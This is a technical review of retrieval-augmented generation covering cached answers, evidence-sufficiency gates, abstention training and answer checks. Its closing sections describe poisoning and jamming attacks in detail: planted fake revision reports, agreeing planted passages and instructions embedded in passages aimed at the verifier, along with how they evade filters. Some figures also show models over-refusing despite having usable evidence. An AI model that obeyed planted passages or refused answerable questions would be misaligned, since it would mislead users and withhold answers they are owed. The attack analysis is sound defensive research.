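| Finance and news | 15 hours | 1.5 hours | 4.0 hours | 9.3 hours |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes | 48 minutes | 1.9 hours |

If an answer is too old, the system falls back on the stored list and generates a new answer from the pages. It never stores results about traffic, weather or live streams.

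The half-life for historical facts is only 22 days because it measures changes to the page, not to the fact. A small language model reviewed 396 changed pages and judged that 34.3% of the changes affected the answer. The limits are therefore stricter than they need to be and cause some extra searches.

In a simulation with results up to a day old, this rule avoided 98% of searches, and 3.3% of the reused results came from pages that had changed. A method that used similarity and a fixed expiry time avoided 72% of searches, and 14.9% of its reused results were stale. The savings would be smaller in most real systems, because the test included up to four rewordings of each question.

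Asking the server whether a page has changed worked badly on the open web. The request took 565 milliseconds on average, and only 11.3% of servers replied that the page was unchanged. A company's own document store can usually give a version number, so the pump manufacturer could check that instead.

Reusing answers also risks matching the wrong question. Mansoor and colleagues collected 20 pairs of similar questions about different things, such as the prices of the iPhone 16 and the iPhone 16 Pro. A system that checked only similarity would have reused the answer in all 20 pairs. Requiring the same names in both questions prevented reuse in 15 of them. A store of answers about Model K pumps would need a check like this if the firm also sold a Model K2.

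The second problem is a document that a newer one has replaced. The document store needs to record which report supersedes which, because language models often miss replacements, as the tests with replaced clauses showed.

Finding the update may also not be enough if the old text stays in place. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, with stored text that had gone out of date. Although a search ranked the correct update first every time, on two-step questions the model scored at least 64 points lower than it did with the full context. The paper notes that the model's limited reasoning may have contributed. The result is still a reason to remove D when C arrives, so that the generator does not have to choose between them.

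### Searching for evidence against the answer

A retry searches for missing information and a refresh searches for new information, but neither searches for evidence that the current answer is wrong, so the system could miss the audit in E. *FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025) adds this search. The system drafts an answer, writes queries to find evidence that contradicts it, and uses an entailment model to compare the draft with each passage retrieved. If the probability of a contradiction is at least 0.5 for any passage, the generator rewrites the answer using the new evidence.

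One test question is whether doctors recommend defibrillation when a patient's heart has flatlined. The system's draft answer was that defibrillation can restart the heart, as it does on television. The second search found medical guidelines that recommend CPR instead, and the system corrected the answer.

Ravishankara tested the system with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It answered about 80% correctly with either of two document collections. Prompted versions of Self-RAG and Corrective RAG, given the same search limit, scored between 71% and 74%. The system changed its draft on 24.5% of questions with one collection and 29.3% with the other, which contained more counter-evidence.

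With the second collection, the method also got 57 questions wrong that Corrective RAG had answered correctly, though it answered 107 correctly that Corrective RAG had missed. One contradictory passage is enough to overturn a draft, even if the draft is correct. If the draft answer is "3.6%", for example, the search might return the interim report in D, which gives 2%. The gate should check the date and scope of the counter-evidence before accepting it, as it would for any other conflict.

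The gain may also be smaller on ordinary questions, because TruthfulQA consists of questions where the obvious answer is often wrong. A search for counter-evidence makes most sense where a mistake would be expensive. The pump manufacturer could run one before putting a failure share in a contract, rather than for every query.

### Delay and cost

Each extra round adds a search, a judgement and more text for the model to read. Mansoor and colleagues say an ordinary web-based answer takes more than three seconds, so three full rounds in sequence could take nine or more. Li and colleagues warn that LLatrieval may not suit tasks that need fast responses or handle many queries at once.

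Published figures for time and computation often leave out part of the system. Corrective RAG took 0.512 seconds per question, compared with 0.363 for plain RAG, but these times exclude searching and processing documents. Luo counted the searches saved but not the computation used by the stopping model, so the system as a whole may have used more computation. Pu's token counts include the verifier, and they show that BeliefRAG used 38% more tokens than a single search, with an F1 of 0.572 instead of 0.514.

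*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a November 2026 survey, concludes that a fixed sequence of steps may be more efficient and reliable for simple questions. A loop can come close to that efficiency if most questions pass the first check. On QAMPARI, where 83% did, LLatrieval looked at an average of 64.5 candidate documents per question, compared with 50 for a single search. The first check still delayed every answer, but only the remaining 17% of questions needed another search.

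## What the gate does to wrong answers and to the share of questions answered

A gate delays every answer, so it has to improve answers enough to justify the wait. How much it can improve them depends on what the generator would have done with the same passages. If the generator already declined whenever the evidence was insufficient, a gate would add only delay and false blocks.

### How generators respond with and without enough evidence

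Joren and colleagues studied this with models from 2024 on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and FreshQA. FreshQA contains questions about changing facts and comes with hand-picked web pages. A verifier labelled the passages for each question as sufficient or insufficient, and another model graded the responses. The passages were sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions, but for fewer than 45% in each of the other two.

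The generators declined less often once they had passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this drop is intended, since a model that has received the answer should stop declining. But wrong answers can rise too. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, an open model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The second figure covers only the questions where the search failed, and those questions may be harder, so the passages probably caused only part of the increase.

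Sufficient evidence did not prevent errors either. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o correctly answered 83.4% of questions with sufficient passages, and Gemma 2 27B correctly answered 23.3%. When the generators failed on such questions, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Some answers were marked wrong because they correctly followed a source that disagreed with the reference answer. In other cases, the generator had all the facts but combined them badly or got the arithmetic wrong. Joren and colleagues could not determine the cause of many of the errors.

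### Right answers from insufficient passages

The three strongest models were also right on about 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages. A gate that blocks every such question loses these answers, so it matters where they come from. Joren and colleagues sorted them into eight types, which come down to four causes:

- **Luck.** A guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and asking whether Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie has more members leaves only two choices. If a question is ambiguous, the model may happen to guess the intended meaning.
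- **Partial help from the passages.** One question asks which role an actress from *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The passages list the actresses but not their sitcom roles, so the model has to supply the role from stored knowledge. Other questions need long cross-referencing, such as counting the cyclists who won three major races in the same year.
- **Stored knowledge alone.** GPT-4o answered 48% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without any passages.
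- **Labelling errors.** The verifier or the grader was wrong.

The researchers believe that stored knowledge explains most of these answers. But some remained after they removed questions a model could answer without passages, so insufficient evidence can still help a generator.

The share of right answers was much lower on the 115 hand-labelled questions used to test the verifier. The researchers had chosen questions that depended on the passages.

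| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 34.6% |

The models declined the remaining questions. Only about 50 questions had insufficient passages, so each one shifts the percentage by about two points. The difference from the public datasets is still large, and it supports using a gate on private documents. No model learned the Model K results in training, so blocking insufficient evidence about the pumps would lose few right answers.

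### Newer models

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models three-part questions and reference material that covered only some of the parts. One question asked whether visa applicants must pay a health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the family is covered. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and the older Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%.

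Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material, and to say when it did not cover a part, reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. Llama then withheld answers to 7% of the parts the material did cover. The remaining errors mostly overstated the evidence. For example, the models turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". The measured frequency of such errors depended on the judge. On covered parts, Claude Haiku 4.5 found an added claim in 2% of Haiku's answers and 8% of Llama's, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one in 17% and 19%.

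Mohammadi's pilot used 30 cases written by one person, and it doesn't show that an instruction can replace a gate. The 12 generators that Chen and colleagues told to abstain still answered at least 40% of the questions that had insufficient evidence. Many of those questions came with evidence that nearly answered them, whereas Mohammadi's material left out whole parts of the answer. The pilot does show a weakness of gates that give one verdict per question. If the evidence covers only two parts of a three-part question, blocking it withholds two good answers, but if the gate passes it, the generator may invent the third. A checklist verdict avoids this if the gate also reports the missing part to the generator.

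A model can use documents well and still invent answers. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) asked models about things that did not exist in its simulated documents. With 128,000 tokens of text, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% for using the documents correctly, but it invented information about such things 30.4% of the time. Most models invented more when they had more text. The rate for GLM-4.6 rose from 10.2% to 78.6%, which is a reason not to let a retry loop keep adding passages.

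Commercial products also differ widely. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), Gemini answered in 53 of 54 trials where the documents had a deliberate gap, OpenAI's product in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9. The paper calls CustomGPT.ai "the vendor system", so the comparison may not be neutral. It also reports that 11% of CustomGPT.ai's refusals came with citations, which suggests that the product was sometimes too cautious and refused even though it had found usable evidence.

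### What a gate does to 1,000 questions

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions and the search finds sufficient evidence for 600. The generator answers 85% of these correctly and 10% wrongly, and declines the rest. Of the other 400, it answers 40% correctly and 40% wrongly. These rates are invented, but they are close to those of the stronger 2024 models on public questions. The gate correctly classifies the evidence for 93% of the questions in each group, and the system abstains whenever the gate classifies the evidence as insufficient.

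| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, sufficient evidence | 510 | 60 | 30 |
| No gate, insufficient evidence | 160 | 160 | 80 |
| **No gate, total** | **670** | **220** | **110** |
| Gate, sufficient evidence | 474 | 56 | 70 |
| Gate, insufficient evidence | 11 | 11 | 378 |
| **Gate, total (rounded)** | **486** | **67** | **448** |

With the gate, accuracy on answered questions rises from 75% to 88%, while the share of questions answered falls from 89% to 55%. The gate removes 153 wrong answers and about 185 right ones. If a refusal does neither good nor harm, the gate is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

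About 149 of the 185 lost answers were right but lacked sufficient evidence, and only 36 came from false blocks. Losing the 149 may not matter to an operator whose users must be able to check every answer, but it does matter for a general-knowledge assistant.

The result is different for private documents. If the generator instead has the same rates as Gemini 1.5 Pro had on the hand-labelled questions, the same gate removes 156 wrong answers and only 71 right ones.

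A verifier that made no mistakes would remove only seven more wrong answers than the 93% verifier, leaving 510 right answers and 60 wrong ones. In those 60 cases, the generator had enough evidence and still got the answer wrong.

A weaker gate can remove many more right answers for each wrong one, and 93% is optimistic for new data, as SURE-RAG's poor result on HaluBench showed. Chen and colleagues put their scorer, RINSE, in front of the 12 generators and set its threshold on training data. The share of questions answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% when evidence was insufficient and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. The gate therefore blocked about 20% of the answers that lacked sufficient evidence and 9% of those that had it, and it cut generation time by 13.3%. At those rates, the gate in the example would remove 37 wrong answers and 78 right ones, and selective accuracy would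 barely change, at 76%. A stricter threshold would remove more answers of both kinds, right and wrong.

### If the gate and the generator fail on the same questions

The calculation assumes that the gate and the generator err independently within each group, so the generator is equally likely to get a question wrong whether or not the gate misjudges it. The result depends on which questions make up the gate's 28 false passes and 42 false blocks.

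| Which questions the gate misjudges | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the generator's errors | 486 | 67 |
| False passes all become wrong answers | 474 | 84 |
| False passes all become wrong answers, and false blocks hit only right ones | 468 | 88 |
| False passes all become wrong answers, and false blocks hit only wrong ones | 510 | 46 |

The second row is a realistic worry. If a verifier takes passage B's laboratory figure for the field result, a generator may easily do the same. Using one model for both jobs probably makes such shared mistakes more common. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models answered 2,350 questions using misleading passages. They repeated the false answer from the passages 59.6% of the time and gave the right answer from stored knowledge only 4.3% of the time. This shows that a generator may rarely correct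 a misleading passage that the gate has wrongly passed, but the test had no separate gate, so it doesn't measure how often a verifier and a generator make the same mistake.

Shared weaknesses can also help, as in the last row. If neither model can combine the facts needed to answer a question, the false block prevents a wrong answer.

An operator can measure the overlap directly by running the generator on a sample of questions without the gate, recording what the gate would have decided, and counting the wrong answers among the false passes and false blocks.

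### A threshold on a combined score

Because generators are sometimes right without sufficient evidence, Joren and colleagues argue against abstaining on every verdict of "insufficient". They combine the verdict with the generator's confidence in a logistic regression that predicts hallucination. Turned around to give the chance that the answer is right, it has the form

P(right) = σ(α + w₁c + w₂s)

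where c is the generator's confidence, s is 1 if the evidence is sufficient and 0 if not, and σ converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. The system answers if P(right) reaches a threshold.

For open models, they estimated confidence by sampling 20 answers to each question and asking the model five times whether an answer was correct. For proprietary models, where that would have cost too much, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each and used the higher probability. Both methods require running the generator first, so they don't save any generation. The sufficiency label came from FLAMe, the smaller of their two prompted verifiers.

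With made-up weights α = −2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1.5, and a threshold of 0.6, the decisions would be:

| Confidence | Evidence | P(right) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | sufficient | 0.90 | answer |
| 0.9 | insufficient | 0.67 | answer |
| 0.4 | sufficient | 0.67 | answer |
| 0.4 | insufficient | 0.31 | abstain |

The method in the second row keeps right answers that a strict gate would block. It would also let through "2%" as the answer to the engineer's question if the generator was confident about passage B. Because the method is designed to produce correct answers whether or not the evidence supports them, it suits public facts better than company records.

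Adding the sufficiency label to the model's confidence raised selective accuracy on HotpotQA by more than 10% for Gemma 2 27B at the strictest thresholds, and by over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. It did not help Gemma on MuSiQue, where the regression gave the label a weight of zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and the researchers suggest that its confidence already predicted most of the errors.

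In *Generate but Verify*, Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with other 2024 models. They measured the area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage, where higher is better. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions.

| Signals | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Falcon 3B | Falcon 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions: confidence alone | 68.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 | 69.7 | 76.7 |
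| with a sufficiency check | 67.3 | 70.1 | 78.9 | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| with a check of the draft answer | 72.9 | 74.3 | 79.6 | 74.3 | 77.5 |
| BioASQ: confidence alone | 25.5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 63.6 | 73.2 |
| with a sufficiency check | 22.7 | 60.7 | 74.9 | 63.1 | 70.9 |
| with a check of the draft answer | 31.3 | 66.4 | 76.5 | 67.6 | 74.0 |

Adding the sufficiency check to confidence helped the two larger Llama models by 2 to 4 points, but the other three models did slightly worse with it on both datasets. These results are less clear than Filice and colleagues' conclusion that adding the check consistently matches or beats confidence alone. Each model judged sufficiency for itself with a single yes-or-no verdict, so the small models probably did worse because they judged it poorly.

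### Training the generator to decline

A generator that has learned to decline needs no separate verifier or extra model call, but an early attempt to train one did not work. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, with the answers to 400 of them replaced by "I don't know". In one version the 400 were chosen at random, and in another they were examples with insufficient evidence. On MuSiQue, the model before this training answered 28.8% of questions correctly, declined 11.8% and got 59.4% wrong. After training on the insufficient-evidence version, it answered 23.0% correctly, declined only 2.2% and got 74.8% wrong. Training on the ordinary answers alone had eliminated refusals, so the "I don't know" examples had some effect, but not enough to bring refusals back to their original rate.

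Three methods from 2026 use more careful training examples. Each trains the model on similar passages with and without the needed evidence, so the model cannot simply learn to decline whenever the text is off-topic.

**GRACE.** Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries responses and receives a reward for each. They build the examples from real search results. In half of them, they make sure that the supporting passage is present, and in the other half they replace it with a distractor. The reward builds up in stages:

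1. The response earns 0.5 for using the required format, and nothing if it does not.
2. It earns another 1 for correctly marking the evidence as sufficient or insufficient. If the mark is wrong, the reward stops at 0.5.
3. If the evidence is sufficient and the model marked it so, it earns more for quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer.

When the model marks the evidence as insufficient, it may still offer an answer from stored knowledge. The evaluation counts this as abstaining because the response carries a disclaimer, so a correct answer gets no extra credit.

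**Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training.** Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, arrange four contexts for each question in order. For the year of birth of the director of *Parasite*, they might look like this:

| Level | Context | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A passage about another film | abstain |
| 1 | Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite* | abstain |
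| 2 | Level 1, plus Bong's year of birth | 1969 |
| 3 | Level 2, plus an award for the film | 1969 |

The model's score at level i is sᵢ = log p(answer) − log p(abstain), which is positive when it prefers to answer. One part of the training loss acts on the step from level 1 to level 2:

max(0, s₁ + m) + max(0, m − s₂)

This term is zero only if the score is at most −m just before the evidence becomes sufficient and at least m just after. Other terms train the model to produce the target outputs, penalise a drop in the score at level 3 and help preserve its answers to ordinary questions.

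**Regime Boundary Alignment.** Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, use three contexts for each question: the supporting documents, the same documents plus distractors, and the distractors alone. The loss is

ℓ(answer | support) + α·ℓ(answer | support and distractors) + γ·ℓ(abstain | distractors)

where ℓ is the negative log probability of the target text, α = 1 and γ = 0.5. Without the last term, the loss is the same for a model that declines on distractors and one that guesses. Ordinary training on answers therefore gives a model no reason to decline.

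Each pair of figures below gives the result for the comparison model first, then for the model trained with the method. GRACE's comparison models had a prompt with examples of answering and refusing. For the other two methods, the comparison model was trained only to answer.

| Method, model and test | Answered without sufficient evidence | Quality of answers when evidence was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
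| GRACE, Qwen3-4B, QASPER (scientific papers) | 57.8% → 25.1% | 78.8% → 74.3% right |
| GRACE, Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 39.2% → 33.8% | 89.5% → 91.6% right |
| GRACE, Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 10.8% → 55.4% | 27.4% → 88.9% right |
| Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training, Qwen2.5-3B, three datasets | 77.8% → 9.5% | F1 of 0.660 → 0.584 |
| Regime Boundary Alignment, Qwen3-8B, four datasets | 100% → 0% | 66.1% → 66.1% exact match |

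On QASPER, Qwen3-4B declined about 82 more of the 251 unanswerable questions after GRACE training, but got about 55 fewer of the 1,200 answerable ones right. On HotpotQA, by contrast, Llama declined 89.2% of the unanswerable questions before training and got only 27.4% of the answerable ones right. After training, it got most of the answerable questions right but also answered more than half of the unanswerable ones. GRACE can therefore make a model either more or less likely to answer without sufficient evidence, depending on how the model behaved before training.

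Sato and colleagues' model was cautious, but it also declined 23.4% of ordinary answerable questions. A simpler method, which trains the model to output a rejection token when evidence is insufficient, did almost as well. It answered 10.1% of the unanswerable questions and had a slightly higher F1 of 0.590. With a single training run, these differences mean little, so most of the improvement probably comes from simply including examples with insufficient evidence in training. The rejection method was also more stable when given extra evidence, meeting the stability test at level 3 in 90.4% of cases, compared with 71.9% for Sato and colleagues' method. Their method's lower stability is a drawback in a system that retries, because each new search adds passages.

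Regime Boundary Alignment reduced unsupported answers from 100% to 0%, but instructing the untrained model to abstain was enough to reduce them to 33.2%. With that prompt, however, the model correctly answered only 30.1% of the questions that had supporting evidence. The prompt worked well on the multi-step datasets but failed on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where the model still answered 99.6% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the model was most likely to have memorised those answers.

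The model was trained on examples with either all the supporting evidence or none of it, and it learned to recognize only that kind of gap. When one supporting document was present and the rest of the chain was missing, it still answered 83.1% of the time. Sato and colleagues trained on partial evidence, and their model declined 93.4% of the time at levels 0 and 1 combined. Using distractors from unrelated questions also weakened Regime Boundary Alignment, and the model still answered 66.6% of unsupported questions.

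Another limitation is that the second context trains the model to answer even when documents conflict. This makes sense when the conflicting document is a distractor, but neither passage C nor passage E is known to be wrong, so the training could encourage the model to favor one without good reason.

Chen and colleagues argue against training the generator to abstain. The operator has to repeat the training for every new model, cannot choose the training objective for a model available only through an API, and may lose the behaviour in later training. They also object that such training rewards what the model already knows instead of what the passages establish. That objection applies when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, but these three methods take their targets from the evidence. The practical objections still hold, and they favour a separate gate for anyone who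 uses a model through an API or changes models often. For anyone running their own small model, training can remove more unsupported answers than RINSE did, provided that the examples include the gaps that real searches leave.

### Checking the draft instead

A gate cannot remove errors that the generator makes when the evidence is good, but a check on the draft answer can. *PAVE* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check. The system extracts short facts relevant to the question from the passages, drafts an answer from them, and scores from 0 to 1 how well the facts support the draft. If the score is below a threshold, the system revises the draft. This takes three model calls, or four with a revision.

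They tested it with GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. PubMedQA has biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, and SQuAD has questions whose answer is a phrase in the passage.

| System | PubMedQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 71.2% | 62.4% |
| Support score on whole passages | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| PAVE | 73.3% | 95.1% |

The SQuAD result is hard to interpret because some of the gain may come from shorter answers being easier to grade as correct. On a sample of 100 questions, the median answer shrank from 71 tokens with the simpler support score to two with PAVE, which matches the length of the reference answers. On those questions, PAVE fixed 23 of 25 errors and made one correct answer wrong. Huang and colleagues call the work preliminary.

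PAVE revises weak answers, and no option to abstain was measured, so the share of questions answered stays the same. It also does not search again, so if the passages are only A and B, revising the answer cannot supply the failure share from the field trial.

Filice and colleagues compared checks made before and after drafting an answer. Checking the draft worked better with every model in their selective-answering test, as the earlier table shows, and it also better predicted whether the passages were sufficient. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that methods based on a generated answer did barely better than chance on fabricated news. Differences between the tests could explain this. Filice and colleagues used questions that a single passage could answer. For models of up to 10 billion parameters, they also used a dedicated entailment model to check the draft, but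 used the generator itself for the check before it.

A separate check also helped larger generators less. Filice and colleagues scored each system on how precisely and completely it identified supported, correct answers. Llama 3B scored 54.7 when it had to reason through worked examples and decline by itself, and 59.0 when a separate check reviewed its draft. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 72.3 without the separate check and 72.5 with it.

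They also tried having the model answer from stored knowledge, instead of declining, when a check failed. On BioASQ, where half the questions lacked sufficient passages, this raised Llama 70B's accuracy by 10.4% with a check after the draft and 7.4% with a check before it. Accuracy rose little or not at all on two datasets where the passages were usually sufficient. Answering from stored knowledge keeps the share of questions answered high, but these answers have no retrieved evidence behind them, so the system should tell the user.

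The two kinds of check can be combined. In the example with 1,000 questions, 56 of the 67 wrong answers that get past the gate have sufficient evidence. A draft check that caught half of these 56 would reduce the total to about 39 wrong answers, fewer than a perfect gate could achieve alone. Any false alarms would also block some of the 486 right answers, and every answered question would need at least one more model call.

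## When documents are planted to mislead the gate

The passages discussed so far, such as an interim count or a laboratory figure, were misleading by accident. But if outsiders can edit a wiki, upload files or publish pages that the search covers, one of them can deliberately write a passage to make the system give a false answer or withhold a true one.

### What the attacker can do and know

Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, sort attackers by whether they can see inside the models and whether they already know some of the documents or training data. In their definition of poisoning, the attacker adds a set of documents P to the collection D, and succeeds if the search R for a target question q returns at least one of them:

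R(q; D ∪ P) ∩ P ≠ ∅

An attacker can plant documents without altering the search or the generator. But getting a planted passage retrieved is easier than getting its false claim into the answer. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, He (2026) planted false values in a copy of the UK's building guidance and asked 150 questions about it. With one planted passage per question, every answer cited the passage, but the false value replaced the true one in only 11% to 16% of answers. With five passages per question, it did so in 22% to 27%.

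How well a defence works also depends on whether the attacker knows about it. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combined a screen for suspicious wording, a trust score for each passage and a vote among three models. Against 500 planted passages from a well-known earlier attack, this cut the attacker's success rate from 79% to 1%. Almost all of the improvement came from the screen recognising one surface pattern. When the researchers removed that pattern and left the false claims unchanged, all 500 passages got through. The altered attack succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it.

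### How a planted passage gets past each check

Suppose a dealer can upload files to the pump manufacturer's document store and adds passage H, a "revised final report" on the 2025 field trial that gives 2 failures out of 250.

H passes the sufficiency check because it names the model and the trial and gives both counts. A stricter checklist wouldn't keep H out, since the dealer can write whatever the list requires. Repeating the question's words may also help H pass, because some verifiers are biased towards passages that do this.

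H contradicts C and E, but it is presented as a revision, which would explain the disagreement. A gate that prefers the latest version would choose H, and a refresh might delete C. In a small test by He, fabricated amendment notices changed three building requirements, and all 18 answers gave the false value as the current rule. Many also gave the true value but described it as superseded, and the automatic scoring marked many of these answers as correct.

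An attacker can also plant several passages that agree with each other. In a test that bypassed the screen, Mohanty and colleagues had three models from different companies answer from the same set of five passages, and varied how many of the five were planted.

| Planted passages out of five | System gave the attacker's answer | Agreement among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
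| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when every passage was false. Extra verifiers don't give independent opinions if they all read the same text.

A passage can also contain instructions to the model, such as a command to treat the evidence as sufficient. The verifier has to read a passage to judge it, so it is exposed to these instructions just as the generator is. An operator can limit the damage by giving the verifier no tools and accepting only a fixed set of verdicts, but a command could still change which verdict it returns. Most of the tests below used false claims rather than commands, so they don't show how well the defences would handle commands.

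### Forcing a refusal or a delay

An attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering may need just one plausible passage that contradicts the true one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites work on "jamming" a system with blocker documents and on using its own guardrails to cause a denial of service.

In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) told a model to look for contradictions and to lean towards "I don't know" when it found any. The model gave that reply on 82% of the attacked questions, even when genuine evidence was available. It also endorsed the false claim on 24% of questions, down from 34% without the instruction. The 82% and 24% add up to more than 100%, which the paper doesn't explain, so both figures are rough.

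A planted conflict can make every targeted question use all the rounds the limit allows. The system by Mohanty and colleagues normally makes three model calls per question. If the models disagree, it drops the least trusted passage and searches again, making up to six calls in total. Even with no planted passages, this step removed a genuine passage on 11 of 100 questions, because the models had worded the same fact differently.

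The researchers' own counts give little support to their further claim that this step made the defended system worse than the undefended one. The step removed a genuine passage on only one question when two passages were planted, and on none when three or four were planted.

### Filters that look for signs of planting

FilterRAG, from Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, relies on the tendency of planted passages to pack in words from the question and the attacker's answer. A small language model first answers the question from each passage separately. The filter then calculates

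density = occurrences of matching words / number of different words in the passage

where a word matches if it is close in meaning to a word in the question or in the small model's answer. It discards the passage if the density is 0.2 or more. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, gives the density and three other features to a trained classifier.

The attackers in the tests either had no access to the search model or knew its parameters, but they did not adapt to the filter. When they had no access and GPT-4o was the generator, the system gave the attacker's answer to 83% to 93% of questions without a filter and 3% to 9% with either version of the filter, close to the 2% to 9% for a system with no planted passages. However, the test favored the filter because each question came with exactly two planted and two genuine passages, and the generator needed two.

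Accuracy was 3 to 9 points lower with FilterRAG than in the system with no planted passages, and 1 to 4 points lower with ML-FilterRAG. The paper's conclusion gives the gap as no more than 0.2%, which doesn't match these results. The researchers attribute the loss mainly to genuine passages that the filters discarded. In this comparison, they did not run the filters on a collection without planted text, so the filters' effect on accuracy there is unknown.

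The filter may discard short, direct answers, which are the passages a sufficiency check is meant to find. Suppose passage C were the single sentence "In the 2025 field trial, 9 of 250 Model K pumps failed." All 12 of its words appear in the engineer's question or in the answer "9 of 250", so its density is 1, five times the threshold. A longer passage would score lower.

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three filters in the Tri-Layer Retrieval Integrity Sieve:

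1. A second embedding model, different from the one used for the search, sorts the passages into three groups by similarity. The sieve keeps the largest group.
2. A program compares the question with the first 20 words of each passage and discards the passage if they overlap too much.
3. A language model answers the question from stored knowledge and discards passages that strongly contradict its answer, unless there is evidence of a legitimate update. If it is unsure, it keeps the passage.

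By default, the third layer runs only when the first two disagree. The table shows how often the attacker's answer appeared on Natural Questions, with GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, as the generator.

| Attacker | No defence | Layers 1 and 2 | All three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the sieve | 67% | 3% | 9% |
| Knows the sieve exists, and rewords the passages | 45% | 32% | 15% |
| Can optimise passages against the search model | about 74% | 53% | 28% |

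Rewording the planted passages got them past the second layer, and nearly all of them were still retrieved. The third layer restored much of the protection but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The researchers did not test attackers who knew the second embedding model or the sieve's settings.

The paper's "clean accuracy" is accuracy with the planted passages present. It was 74% on Natural Questions, compared with 76% without an attack, and 58% on HotpotQA, compared with 74%. As with FilterRAG, these figures don't measure how much the method lowers accuracy on a collection that nobody has attacked.

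The sieve would be a poor fit for the pump manufacturer. With only five retrieved passages, attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time because the grouping was unreliable, though retrieving ten fixed this. The third layer also relies on the model's stored knowledge. On ten questions about events after the model's training, it kept every passage, and it would presumably do the same for questions about Model K. That would leave only the first two layers working, and an attacker who reworded the passages got past those 32% of the time.

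### METEORA: a verifier with written criteria

*Ranking Free RAG* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2026) describes METEORA, in which a model writes rationales, or descriptions of what useful evidence for the question would contain. The system selects the passages that best match these rationales. A verifier, a language model with 8 billion parameters, then judges each selected passage using the question, the rationales and summaries of the passages it has already accepted.

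The verifier assumes that a passage is sound and flags it only if it is more than 90% confident that the passage contradicts well-established facts, contradicts an accepted passage, or fails the criteria in the rationales. The system discards flagged passages. The paper calls a failure to meet the criteria an "instruction violation", but this is not a check for commands hidden in the text.

For the test, the researchers used language models to write false text on legal, financial and academic subjects, then inserted it into documents for 30% of the questions. They did not adapt the attack to the verifier, yet the verifier's F1 at detecting planted text was only 0.33 to 0.51 across six datasets. A filter based on how predictable the wording was scored 0.06 to 0.15.

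Of the verifier's flags, 87% were for failing the criteria and less than 2% were for contradictions. The researchers infer that attackers mainly try to change how the model works, not the facts. But the planted text consisted of false statements, so it is likelier that the verifier seldom recognised them as false. The order of the passages may also matter, because if the verifier accepted H first, C would contradict the accepted evidence.

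The verifier's drawbacks on ordinary documents were small. It added 1.14 seconds per question, and the share of the needed evidence that the system selected fell from 94% to 93% on average.

### Cordon-MAS: keeping raw text away from the generator

As the tests of Xu's judges and BeliefRAG showed, detecting a conflict may not stop a system from giving a one-sided or false answer. Yu and colleagues therefore prevent the generator from reading the retrieved text. Cordon-MAS divides the work among four components:

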